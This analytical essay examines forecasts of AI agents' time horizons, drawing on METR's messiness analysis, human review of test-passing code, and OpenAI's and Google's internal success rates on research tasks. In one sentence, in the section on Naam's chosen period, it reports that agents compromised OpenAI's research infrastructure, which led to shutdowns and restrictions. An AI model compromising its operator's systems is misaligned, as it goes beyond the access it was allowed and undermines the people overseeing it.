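Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much these differences matter. They listed 16 messiness factors and gave each task that takes people a minute or longer one point for every factor present. The factors include limited resources, a changing environment, irreversible mistakes, a novel situation and the need to look for information missing from the instructions.

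At equal length, models did worse on the messier tasks. Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points. Based on the average slope from METR's suite, an agent that completes half of tasks of a given length would complete about 36% of tasks twice as long, a drop of 14 points. One point of messiness therefore lowers success roughly as much as making a task one and a half times as long.

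The suite's tasks also rated as clean, averaging 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, with none above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If each point above 8 reduced performance as much as each point below it, an agent's horizon for writing papers would be roughly 10 to 100 times shorter than its horizon on the suite. At a four-month doubling time, that would make the forecast date 13 to 27 months later. Nobody has tested tasks that messy, so the true effect could well be larger or smaller.

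More important for forecasters, Kwa and colleagues found that models had improved at similar rates on the messier and less messy halves of their tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This counts against the idea that agents were getting better only at clean tasks.

However, the comparison used success rates, and similar gains in percentage points can correspond to different growth in horizons. For example, if the logistic curve has a slope of 1, an agent whose horizon rises from 15 minutes to an hour goes from 20% to 50% on tasks that take a human an hour. An agent whose horizon rises from just under four minutes to 15 goes only from 6% to 20% on the same tasks, although its horizon has also doubled twice. Where models start from a very low success rate, as they did on the messier half, the same gain in percentage points can therefore represent more doublings. If anything,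 this makes METR's finding a little stronger.

Because the suite's tasks range only from very clean to slightly messy, comparing them can't show how fast agents improve at messier work. Kwa and colleagues found little evidence of slower progress on the somewhat more realistic tasks they tried, but they concede that they could not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work needed to automate software engineers' jobs. They suggest that accurate forecasts may require new benchmarks designed to be realistic.

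An analysis of failed runs shows a similar pattern. Of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model from November 2023, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed. For o1, released about a year later, it was only 2 of 32. Recovering from mistakes is very important in messy work, and models had clearly got better at it. But agents still seemed to struggle when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out relevant information.

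### Witkin's objection

No model in METR's paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result instead of the graph METR featured, since METR itself says that messiness captures some of what separates its tasks from hard real-world ones. He adds that METR's work would then have had much less impact.

He is right that the headline horizons were measured on unusually tidy tasks and that many readers missed this, but the 30% figure is a poor replacement for them. A success rate depends on the length of the tasks as well as their messiness, so adding a few dozen ten-minute tasks to the messier half could double it without any change in the models. The figure dates from early 2025, when the best horizon in the paper was under two hours. By the following February, METR had measured a horizon of 12 hours. A low score on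 messy tasks in one year is weak evidence about the next year's score, and the paper's evidence on growth did not support his view.

Witkin's objection could have gone further. He calls the messier half of the tasks the most realistic half, but the suite averages only 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, so much of that half is still very clean. Anyone using his preferred graph to judge how agents would do on a research project in 2025 would also have been misled, and in the same direction.

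Witkin also points out that models may have seen some of the answers. About 34% of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's 2025 suite and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. A real research question has no published solution, so a memorised answer would raise an agent's score without making it better at research.

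Most models' horizons hardly changed when METR excluded the public tasks from TH1.1. This suggests that memorised answers did not create the trend, although Witkin considers a much larger share of the suite at risk than just the public tasks.

### Work that passes its tests

Automatic scoring is the difference researchers have studied most directly, because they can ask a person to judge work that passed. In 2025 METR did this with 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced code that passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks. METR's reviewers judged that none of this code was ready to merge into the main codebase. It often worked as intended but lacked adequate tests or documentation, or fell short of the project's standards in other ways.

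A larger METR study from 2026 used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to open-source programs. Maintainers of some of these programs reviewed solutions that had passed the automatic tests. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the solutions.

A rejection rate of one half has a surprisingly large effect on a 50% horizon. Suppose reviewers reject a fraction q of the work that passes its tests, whatever the length of the task. The probability that an agent produces acceptable work on a task of length t is then

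p = (1 − q) / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the horizon under automatic scoring. Setting p to one half gives the horizon under human review:

h × (1 − 2q)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the consequences for a forecast are as follows.

| Share of passing work that reviewers reject | Horizon under human review | Delay at a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 h | 1.3 months |
| 25% | 0.5 h | 4 months |
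| 40% | 0.2 h | 9.3 months |
| 50% | zero | no date until the share falls |

At a rejection rate of one half, even an agent that passed every automatic test would produce acceptable work only half the time, so its horizon would be zero. The rate probably varies with task length, since a small repair leaves less to object to than a large one. The formula still shows how much the forecast depends on the rate. If reviewers rejected a quarter of the passing work instead, the forecast would be only four months late.

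The studies probably understate how well agents would do at a company, because the agents submitted their work only once. When a human contributor's code lacks documentation, the maintainer points this out, and the contributor adds it and resubmits. An agent could often do the same. If agents could fix half of their rejected solutions this way, a rejection rate of 50% would fall to 25%. Companies can also train models to meet a project's standards, many of which are written down.

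That is harder to do for research. Anyone who checks can see that a test is missing, but a subtly broken experiment can produce the same report as a sound one. A note asking for revisions helps only after someone has found the mistake.

METR's best-known study of real programming work measured how much AI speeds people up, not agents' time horizons. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 issues in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they could, although they believed AI had made them faster. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) said that developers had probably become faster with AI by then, but that the experiment could no longer reliably measure by how much, because many developers didn't want to work without AI and avoided tasks on which they might have to.

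Neither result measures a time horizon. An agent with a long horizon can slow down someone who checks every line it writes, and one that can't finish anything alone can save hours by finding the right file quickly. The trial is useful here mainly because it shows how easily people misjudge how much AI helps them in their own work, which is a reason to be careful with forecasts that rely on researchers' impressions.

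### Tasks that require judgment

In November 2026, METR went beyond asking people to review code. Its update by Kinniment and colleagues introduced the longer TH2 tasks and also covers tasks that depend on judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's report describes two of these judgment tasks.

In the first, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. Designing evaluations is part of METR's real research, and it would score high on the messiness list. A good evaluation has to be hard to game and affordable to run, and it has to measure something that matters, which no program can check. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

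According to the same summary, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true, because a design can barely meet a minimum standard and still not be one that anybody would choose to build. The most cautious reading is that models have improved noticeably within a year but METR still had no use for what they produced.

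In the second task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This skill matters in machine learning because researchers often have to judge an argument before they have any data. Someone who proposes a new training method usually has a few paragraphs of reasoning for why it should work, and a manager has to decide whether that reasoning justifies a week of computing time. The task also keeps agents from using much of what they are good at, since there is no code to run and no score to improve by trial and error.

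Both tasks are weak as evidence because people set the standard. METR's staff might undervalue an evaluation that differs from the kind they build, and good philosophers disagree about arguments. This problem is hard to avoid, because tasks with an objective check would not test the kind of judgment that METR was after.

Results like these are also hard to turn into a growth rate. "Clearly below" and "borderline above" are ratings on a scale with no units, so nobody can say how many doublings lie between them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, a frequent critic of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. He thought a fuller understanding would take much more research.

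The time people take on these tasks is probably a poor measure of how hard the tasks are for models, and the same may be true of other short research judgments. A person can sometimes read an argument and decide whether it holds up in ten minutes, but models with time horizons of many hours are still worse at this than people.

### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026, comes closest to testing the forecast directly. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers from NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The papers had not yet appeared, so the agents could not have memorised the answers. The agents did all of the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases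 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

Two cases are very few. An agent whose work the authors would accept half the time would still fail both cases one time in four. The authors had also answered the same questions, which made them well-informed judges but perhaps hard to please if an agent used a different approach.

The rejections don't contradict METR's trend, either. A conference paper can easily take three work-months, or 500 hours. If success falls with task length at the average rate in METR's suite, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at a task that long only about 5% of the time, so even someone who fully believed the trend should have expected both attempts to fail.

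The agents got through all of the engineering, which takes up much of the time in such a project, but produced research that the authors would not accept. If length were the only problem, the agents should often have got stuck in the engineering. The result fits the evidence from METR's judgment tasks, and it suggests that an agent could have a very long horizon for the engineering in a research project and still be unable to do the project.

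### Constant and widening gaps

Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that agents do worse on messy work than on METR's tasks. The forecast depends on whether agents improve at the same pace on both. A constant gap only delays automation by a fixed amount of time, but if the gap keeps growing, a forecaster needs to know the growth rate on messy work itself.

In the next table, the horizon on METR's suite starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, so it reaches a work-month after 13.5 months. The horizon on messy work starts at two hours.

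| Doubling time on messy work | Gap after one year | Wait for a work-month of messy work | Gap by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8-fold | 26 months | 8-fold |
| 5 months | 12-fold | 32 months | 24-fold |
| 6 months | 16-fold | 38 months | 73-fold |
| 8 months | 23-fold | 51 months | about 670-fold |

In the first row, messiness delays the forecast by exactly a year. In the last row, the delay is more than three years. By the time an agent in that row can do a messy month-long project, its horizon on clean tasks is more than 50 years of work.

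METR's comparison of the two halves of its suite supports a constant gap, but it covers models only up to early 2025. Since then, companies have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks that are harder to verify. Nor had it done so on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write machine-learning code for unusual datasets without outside tools. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of results from before the first reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

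The gap between benchmark tasks and messy projects could plausibly have widened since 2024. If the recent four-month doubling time comes mostly from training on work that can be checked automatically, the older seven-month figure might be a better guess for other work. Naam argues from AI companies' internal data that the gap has been growing.

The gap could also widen because longer projects tend to be messier. A programmer may work alone for an hour, but few people work for a month without changing their plans or depending on a colleague. Lee expects these complications to matter more as agents take on tasks that last weeks or months, and thinks the abilities we can measure may increasingly differ from the ones we care about. He adds that we struggle to judge even human workers on such tasks.

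METR's figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose that each doubling of a project's length adds half a point of messiness. One point offsets a little over half a doubling of the horizon, so half a point offsets about 0.28 of a doubling. For the horizon on real projects to double once, the horizon on clean tasks would then have to double 1.28 times, which takes just over five months instead of four. The gap between the two horizons therefore widens even though the penalty per point of messiness stays constant. METR's comparison would not show this widening, because it looked at messier and cleaner tasks within a suite where even the long tasks are tidy.

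The gap could also narrow. Companies have a strong incentive to train models on their own researchers' work, and models' performance on evaluation design rose from clearly below METR's bar to slightly above it in a year. An agent that learned to ask a colleague about unclear instructions, or to check its results before reporting them, would improve much more on messy tasks than on clean ones.

A modest change in the gap, in either direction, would be hard to detect. If the time horizon on messy work doubled every five months, the gap in the table would grow from 8-fold to 12-fold in a year, but METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview alone spans more than a factor of six. To detect the change, researchers would need to measure several models repeatedly on the same kind of real work, with people judging the results by the same standard each time.

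## Horizons measured on AI companies' own research work

AI companies can observe agents doing messy work every day because their researchers assign such work to agents. OpenAI published success rates for these tasks in September 2026 and revised them in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its model Gemini 4 Argon. At both companies, agents' horizons on this work are much shorter than benchmark results would suggest, and Naam argues that the gap is growing.

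### How OpenAI counted successes

The tasks are requests OpenAI's staff made during their work. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI system, which it calls an agentic classifier, to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a human would need. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

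The September chart leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably raises the success rates, since outcomes are least certain where work is hard to check. Suppose 46 of 100 tasks with a clear outcome succeeded, and 10 of another 50 with an unclear outcome did. The published rate would be 46%, but the true rate across all 150 tasks would be about 37%. The chart also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. A point that barely qualifies is still noisy, because a success rate of 46% in 50 independent sessions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

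The September series runs from January to July, and success generally rose for tasks of every length. However, a task could count as a success even if a person had helped. Over the last six months of the series, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, though that count doesn't distinguish a short reminder from a corrected design. According to the same report, OpenAI had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is consistent with the low success rates because the intern works under human direction.

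In November, OpenAI extended the series to October, revised its method and reported how often agents completed tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | Success rate in March 2026 | Success rate in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Measuring growth from the September chart to the November update will understate it, because the earlier successes include tasks that people helped with.

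Success rates vary widely around the averages, depending on the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August-to-October success rates of 69% in communication, 58% in analysis and 43% in building research infrastructure. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and evaluates models.

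### Naam's comparison

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure above what the company's own data imply to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so the difference between the companies may mean little. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show growth.

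The 80% horizons that Naam infers from the models' ECI scores, about nine and six hours, are 33 and 41 times as long. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast by the leaders of the AI Futures Project, overstates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100. He had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because specialists work faster than METR's testers.

If horizons double every four months, the 33-fold gap (about five doublings) delays a forecast by 20 months, and Google's 41-fold gap delays it by a little over 21. Both figures assume that the internal horizon grows as fast as the benchmark horizon. Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October.

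The next table shows how much this matters. It starts from an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on internal work and one 33 times as long on benchmarks. It assumes that the benchmark horizon doubles every four months, so that horizon reaches a work-month after 17 months.

| Doubling time of the internal 80% horizon | Wait for a work-month of internal tasks | Delay behind the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 37 months | 20 months |
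| 6 months | 56 months | 39 months |
| 12 months | 111 months | 94 months |

If Naam is right only about the size of the gap, forecasters can just add a year and eight months to their predicted dates, but if he is also right about the growth, the delay could be several years.

### Growth at 50% and at 80%

OpenAI's rates for two task lengths are just enough to fit METR's two-parameter curve. The results below use the midpoint of each length range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

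| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope β | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% time horizon hardly grew in seven months, which supports Naam's view. In the same data, the 50% horizon had a doubling time of five months, not far from the pace on METR's tasks. The growth rates differ because agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks. This flattened the curve of success rate against task length, and a flatter curve reaches 80% only at very short task lengths.

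The 80% figure is also fragile, because it lies far below the shortest tasks used in this fit and changes a lot with small changes in the rates. If agents had completed 30% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have more than doubled, to 36 minutes. The worse result on long tasks makes the curve steeper, so it reaches 80% sooner as tasks get shorter. The 50% horizon would have moved only from 2.2 hours to 2.4. The 80% figure's match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since only his figure is adjusted for flawed tasks. He also had more of OpenAI's data than these four rates.

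The gap between benchmark and internal horizons is smaller at a 50% success rate, though still large. If the 50% horizon on benchmarks is about five times the 80% horizon, Naam's 80% horizon of nine hours implies a 50% horizon of roughly 45 hours, about 20 times the internal 2.2 hours.

OpenAI's staff find the agents useful despite their 16-minute horizon. In an internal poll, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's computing power rather than go three months without the best coding agents. On a separate question about staff, the median was 40% of the team's people. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana*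 (2026). Researchers can step in when an agent goes wrong, so they can benefit from using agents on tasks much longer than those the agents can do reliably alone.

### Why the internal horizons are shorter

The most obvious explanation for the 33-fold gap is that METR and OpenAI use different people as the baseline. METR times newcomers, while OpenAI's classifier estimated how long "a human" would take, which might mean a colleague who already knows the code. In a small METR experiment, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Dividing the gap by those factors leaves a gap of about 2-fold to 7-fold.

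That correction is probably too large for longer tasks, because the contractors' extra time looked more like a fixed delay of about 80 minutes. Adding 80 minutes to a 16-minute task makes it six times as long, which accounts for about half of the five doublings, but adding it to a 2.2-hour task brings the total to only 3.5 hours. If so, knowledge of the code explains much of the gap at 80% but little of it at 50%, and none of it at either level if the classifier was already estimating a newcomer's time.

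The benchmark figure is also uncertain, because Naam inferred it from ECI scores. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, about 12 times OpenAI's internal figure of 16 minutes. That ratio is likely too low, since OpenAI's agents in October were probably stronger than a model from April. Still, about one and a half of the five doublings depend on the conversion from ECI scores.

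Other errors would mean the real gap is larger than Naam estimated. TechRadar notes that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, and a classifier may well miss some of them. OpenAI's staff can also use internal models that are stronger than the public ones. If Naam's benchmark figure is for a weaker model than the staff were using, he has understated the gap.

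### Why they might seem to grow more slowly

Differences in whose hours are used to measure task length can't easily explain slow growth, because staff knew their code as well in March as in October. If anything, converting their hours to a newcomer's makes the growth look slower. When 80 minutes are added to both the starting and ending values, the 80% horizon in the fit above rises only from 93 minutes to 96.

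Impossible tasks are a better candidate. Suppose that a share u of requests can't succeed whatever the agent does, perhaps because the data the researcher asked for doesn't exist. The success rate is then

p = (1 − u) / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon on the requests that can succeed. If u is 20%, agents can never exceed 80% overall, and as they improve, impossible requests make up more of their remaining failures. The next table removes those requests from OpenAI's figures, assuming that their share was the same in March and October and for both task lengths.

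| Impossible requests | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 to 2.2 hours | 5 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 1.0 to 3.0 hours | 4.4 months | 15 to 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 1.2 to 4.1 hours | 3.9 months | 19 to 44 minutes | 6 months |

A constant share of bad requests can therefore make an 80% horizon look almost flat while agents are improving quickly. Ten per cent doesn't seem too high for requests that people type in a hurry, but it is only a guess. Although Naam adjusted for bad requests and reports that the uncertainty hardly changes his overall conclusions, it greatly changes the growth rate for these two task lengths.

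A second possibility is that researchers gave agents harder work as the models improved. OpenAI's September report describes people delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time. The chart compares tasks of similar length, so longer tasks alone wouldn't lower the success rates, but harder tasks of the same length would. Suppose agents complete 60% of routine three-hour tasks and 20% of open-ended ones. If the share of open-ended tasks rises from a fifth to a half, overall success falls from 52% to 40% with no change in the agents.

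But OpenAI cautions, according to Infobae, that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Between January and August, agents' output grew notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs, two kinds of work at which they now succeed more than 70% of the time. If such work also became more common among the two-to-eight-hour tasks, the success rate on those tasks would have risen even with the same models. Researchers may also have learned what agents are good at. Without success rates for a fixed mix of tasks, it isn't clear whether changes in delegation hide growth or exaggerate it.

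The period Naam chose was also unusual. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with significant restrictions. In August it confined work on its Astra model to higher-security environments. OpenAI describes the effect on training and experiments but does not link the restrictions to agents' success rates. The restrictions could still have made some tasks harder to finish between June and October, in which case part of the slowdown would be temporary.

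The faster growth of the benchmark horizon is inferred from the ECI. According to iXBT, OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI puts the pace since late 2024 at 14. If every five points double the horizon, it doubles every 3.7 months at the first rate and every 4.3 at the second, and would have grown by a factor of 3.8 or 3.1 between March and October. OpenAI's internal 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 over the same months, before any correction for impossible requests. That difference is too small to establish that the gap between the 50% horizons is widening.

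Naam has shown convincingly that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of the tasks that staff can give an agent and expect it to finish. His case that this gap is widening is weaker, because it depends on the 80% horizon, a few months of data and an inferred comparison. He could still be right, since these data are what one would expect if training on checkable work carried over only partly to other work.

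### Replies, and the missing data from Anthropic

Neither METR nor the AI Futures Project seems to have responded directly to Naam's figures, though both had anticipated part of his point. METR has long warned that its horizons are based on how long tasks take people with little context, and Naam acknowledges that the *AI 2027* forecasters expected a difference, possibly a large one, between benchmark time and real time.

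Some forecasts already allow for missing context. A forecaster who does so by setting the target at a work-year instead of a work-month has added 3.6 doublings. Delaying that forecast by a further 20 months for Naam's gap would count much of the same problem twice. If missing context explained the whole 33-fold gap, only about one and a half doublings, or six months, would remain to add.

People in both groups have welcomed OpenAI's openness. When the company later published measurements of how well its models predict text, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity praised how much data it had been releasing, and Daniel Kokotajlo thanked it for sharing more than Anthropic had. Zvi quotes both in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

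Anthropic has published how much its models speed up training code, along with totals from its ratings of how far AI has automated its work. It also gave METR access to investigate its internal research but redacted parts of the resulting report. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He quotes METR as saying that the redactions cover some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

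Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's on its staff's tasks, so outsiders cannot make Naam's comparison for its models. Such data would be useful because METR has measured several of those models directly. With success rates by task length from the months when Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview, one could compare the model's measured benchmark horizon with its horizon on internal work without using the ECI.

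## What could slow or speed up the trend

Nearly all published forecasts of when agents will reach a work-month or work-year horizon assume that each future doubling will take as long as the last. METR's measurements can't confirm this, because a trend that is about to speed up or level off can look steady for years.

### Three curves through the same points

Suppose the best 50% horizon grows from one hour to 16 hours in 16 months, slightly more slowly than it did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Mythos Preview. At least three kinds of curve fit that history. The horizon may grow exponentially, doubling every four months. It may grow faster than exponentially, with the first doubling taking 4.7 months and each later one taking 10% less time than the one before. Or it may follow an S-shaped curve that levels off at 200 hours, a little more than a month of full-time work.

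| Months from the start | Doubling every four months | Each doubling 10% shorter | Levelling off at 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 8 | 4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 16 hours | 15 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 120 hours | 49 hours |
| 32 | 256 hours | 2,100 hours | 113 hours |

For the first 16 months, the curves stay within about 15% of one another. That gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in measuring a single model, since METR's interval for Mythos runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. After another 16 months, one curve has reached a year of work, while another is still below a month.

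In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight curve shapes on several measures of AI progress, including METR's time horizons and the ECI. It fitted each curve to the earlier models, checked how well the curve predicted the results of models from the next six months, then added another model and repeated the test. The shapes ranged from a straight line, which on a logarithmic scale means steady exponential growth, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. On METR's horizons, the ECI and a mathematics index, the shape that predicted best was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (those that write out their reasoning before answering) and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

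Epoch AI's analysis supports a trend break in 2024 followed by steady growth, as a constant four-month doubling time assumes. But several curves in which the doubling time keeps shrinking also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. Its main test covered predictions only six months ahead, while forecasting when agents will complete tasks that take a person a work-year means predicting at least two years ahead, where the curves differ most. The cause of the break is also uncertain, because reasoning models appeared in the same few months that companies were using more reinforcement learning and giving models more computing power for each answer.

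### The argument for ever-shorter doublings

An agent that can do one-hour tasks may lack several skills that a ten-hour task requires, such as keeping a plan up to date or noticing that an early result was wrong. It is much harder to name a skill that a two-year project requires and a one-year project doesn't. If agents learn missing skills at a steady rate, and each further doubling requires fewer new ones, the doublings should come faster and faster. In METR's 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues mention the extreme case of an AI that could do everything people can, however long it takes them. Its horizon would be infinite, which steady doubling could never produce.

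To put this into a forecast, let the first doubling take D months and each later one r times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

The table uses D = 4 and starts from 16 hours in April 2026, as the constant-rate forecasts did.

| Change in each doubling | Wait for a work-month | Wait for a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 10.6 months | 15.8 months |
| 10% shorter | 12.0 months | 20.8 months |
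| None | 13.5 months | 27.9 months |
| 10% longer | 15.2 months | 37.7 months |

The shape of the curve hardly affects when the horizon reaches a work-month, because only 3.4 doublings remain, too few for changes in the doubling time to compound much. For a work-year, the shape can move the date by up to 22 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, all future doublings together take 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in August 2029.

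How much to trust such a date depends almost entirely on what the forecaster already believed. One of the 2025 paper's authors later explained that the team left out a faster-than-exponential forecast because it would have been too speculative. The team could not determine from the data whether to shorten each doubling by 10% or 20%, a choice that, as the table shows, moves the work-year date by five months.

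Whether an AI's horizon can become infinite also depends partly on how the horizon is defined. METR bases a task's length on how long it took the people who succeeded at it. Andrew Wiles needed about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed before him, so calling it a seven-year task badly understates its difficulty. An AI that completed half of all the tasks that take successful people ten years would have only a ten-year horizon, even though it might already outperform everyone. Horizons measured this way could keep growing smoothly indefinitely without becoming infinite. A forecaster who still requires an infinite horizon has set a harder target, which is a reason to expect a later date.

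This doesn't refute the argument about skills, but the argument is still an intuition, because Fithian's estimates of how hard each doubling is stop well short of month-long tasks.

### Training compute

AI companies have trained each generation of models with much more computing power, or compute, than the last. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what would happen to time horizons if compute grew more slowly. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If the relationship is a power law, the growth rates add up:

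growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when compute, adjusted for efficiency, rises by 1%. The model also assumes that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute too, so in the long run efficiency grows in proportion to the compute available for experiments. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves both terms in the bracket, and the horizon takes twice as long to double.

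Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so they differ mainly in compute. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with compute in roughly straight lines, and a single slope for all the lines explained about 91% of the variation within each series. The lines flattened slightly at the top. Correcting for how developers had balanced model size against training data removed some of the flattening and raised the share of variation explained to 95%. The researchers inferred most of these horizons from benchmark scores, and they do not treat two families as decisive evidence.

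The study's forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Under this forecast, agents reach a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate four years later than on the simple trend (2033 instead of 2029), and at an 80% success rate seven years later. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the required doublings happen after compute growth slows.

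Those dates assume the old seven-month doubling time. At the recent pace, a compute slowdown would cause a much shorter delay, because more of the doublings would come before it. Suppose compute growth halves at the start of 2028 and horizon growth halves with it. If horizons had been doubling every four months since April 2026, they would have passed a work-month before the slowdown, and they would reach a work-year about seven months later than without it. With a seven-month doubling time, the delay in reaching a work-year would be 28 months.

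The close link between time horizons and compute is also less certain than it was in 2025. For years, both grew three- or fourfold annually. A four-month doubling time means horizons grow eightfold a year, so either each unit of compute has started to yield more, or something else is driving the growth.

Tadepalli, drawing on the same study, attributes 46% of horizon growth to better algorithms, with a range from 31% to 71%. If compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving as fast as they do now, horizons would grow at 46% of their present rate. A four-month doubling time would become 8.7 months, and the wait for a one-work-month horizon would rise from 13.5 months to 29. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the delay would be longer, because a shortage of compute would also gradually slow the search for better algorithms.

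The forecast could be too pessimistic if agents take over a large part of the research. The model deliberately leaves this possibility out by treating compute as the only limit on algorithmic research, so adding a million automated researchers would make no difference. The study limits its forecast to cases where this assumption is roughly true, or to the period before it stops being true. It is therefore a good guide to what happens if AI research stays mostly unautomated, but it offers little help in predicting whether research will stay that way.

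### Reinforcement learning as a one-off gain

Reinforcement learning has produced many of the gains since 2024. It began with a small share of training compute, so companies could temporarily scale it up much faster than they could buy chips. If the compute for reinforcement learning grows tenfold a year and total training compute grows 3.5-fold, a 5% share rises to 14% after one year and 41% after two. The share would have to exceed 100% in the third year, so from then on compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total.

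This is why *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. The gain already made would remain. After two years of doubling every three and a half months, horizons are about ten times as long as the old pace would have made them, which puts them two years ahead of the old trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of notes on LessWrong, suspects that reinforcement learning's share of training compute may already be too high to double again.

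If horizons double every four months until the end of 2026 and every seven months afterwards, they reach a work-month at the end of August 2027, three and a half months later than without the slowdown. They reach a work-year in October 2029, a delay of 14 months. So even someone confident that the gain from reinforcement learning is running out should change a work-month forecast only a little.

METR's measurements up to April 2026 showed no such slowdown. The argument also depends on nothing replacing reinforcement learning once its share of training compute stops rising. *METR Time Horizons* points out that reinforcement learning raised capabilities while using only a fraction of training compute, which suggests that progress depends less on compute than people had thought. Another method could do the same, but nobody can predict when.

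### The cost of running agents

Time horizons measure whether agents can finish tasks but don't account for the cost of running them. Toby Ord argues that this cost has also been rising exponentially, and that some models now cost nearly as much per hour as people do. METR has responded with an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder reports is meant to show when agents become more expensive than humans. The first results don't cover models released since mid-2026. Anthropic says one of these, Claude Opus 5, needs 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance.

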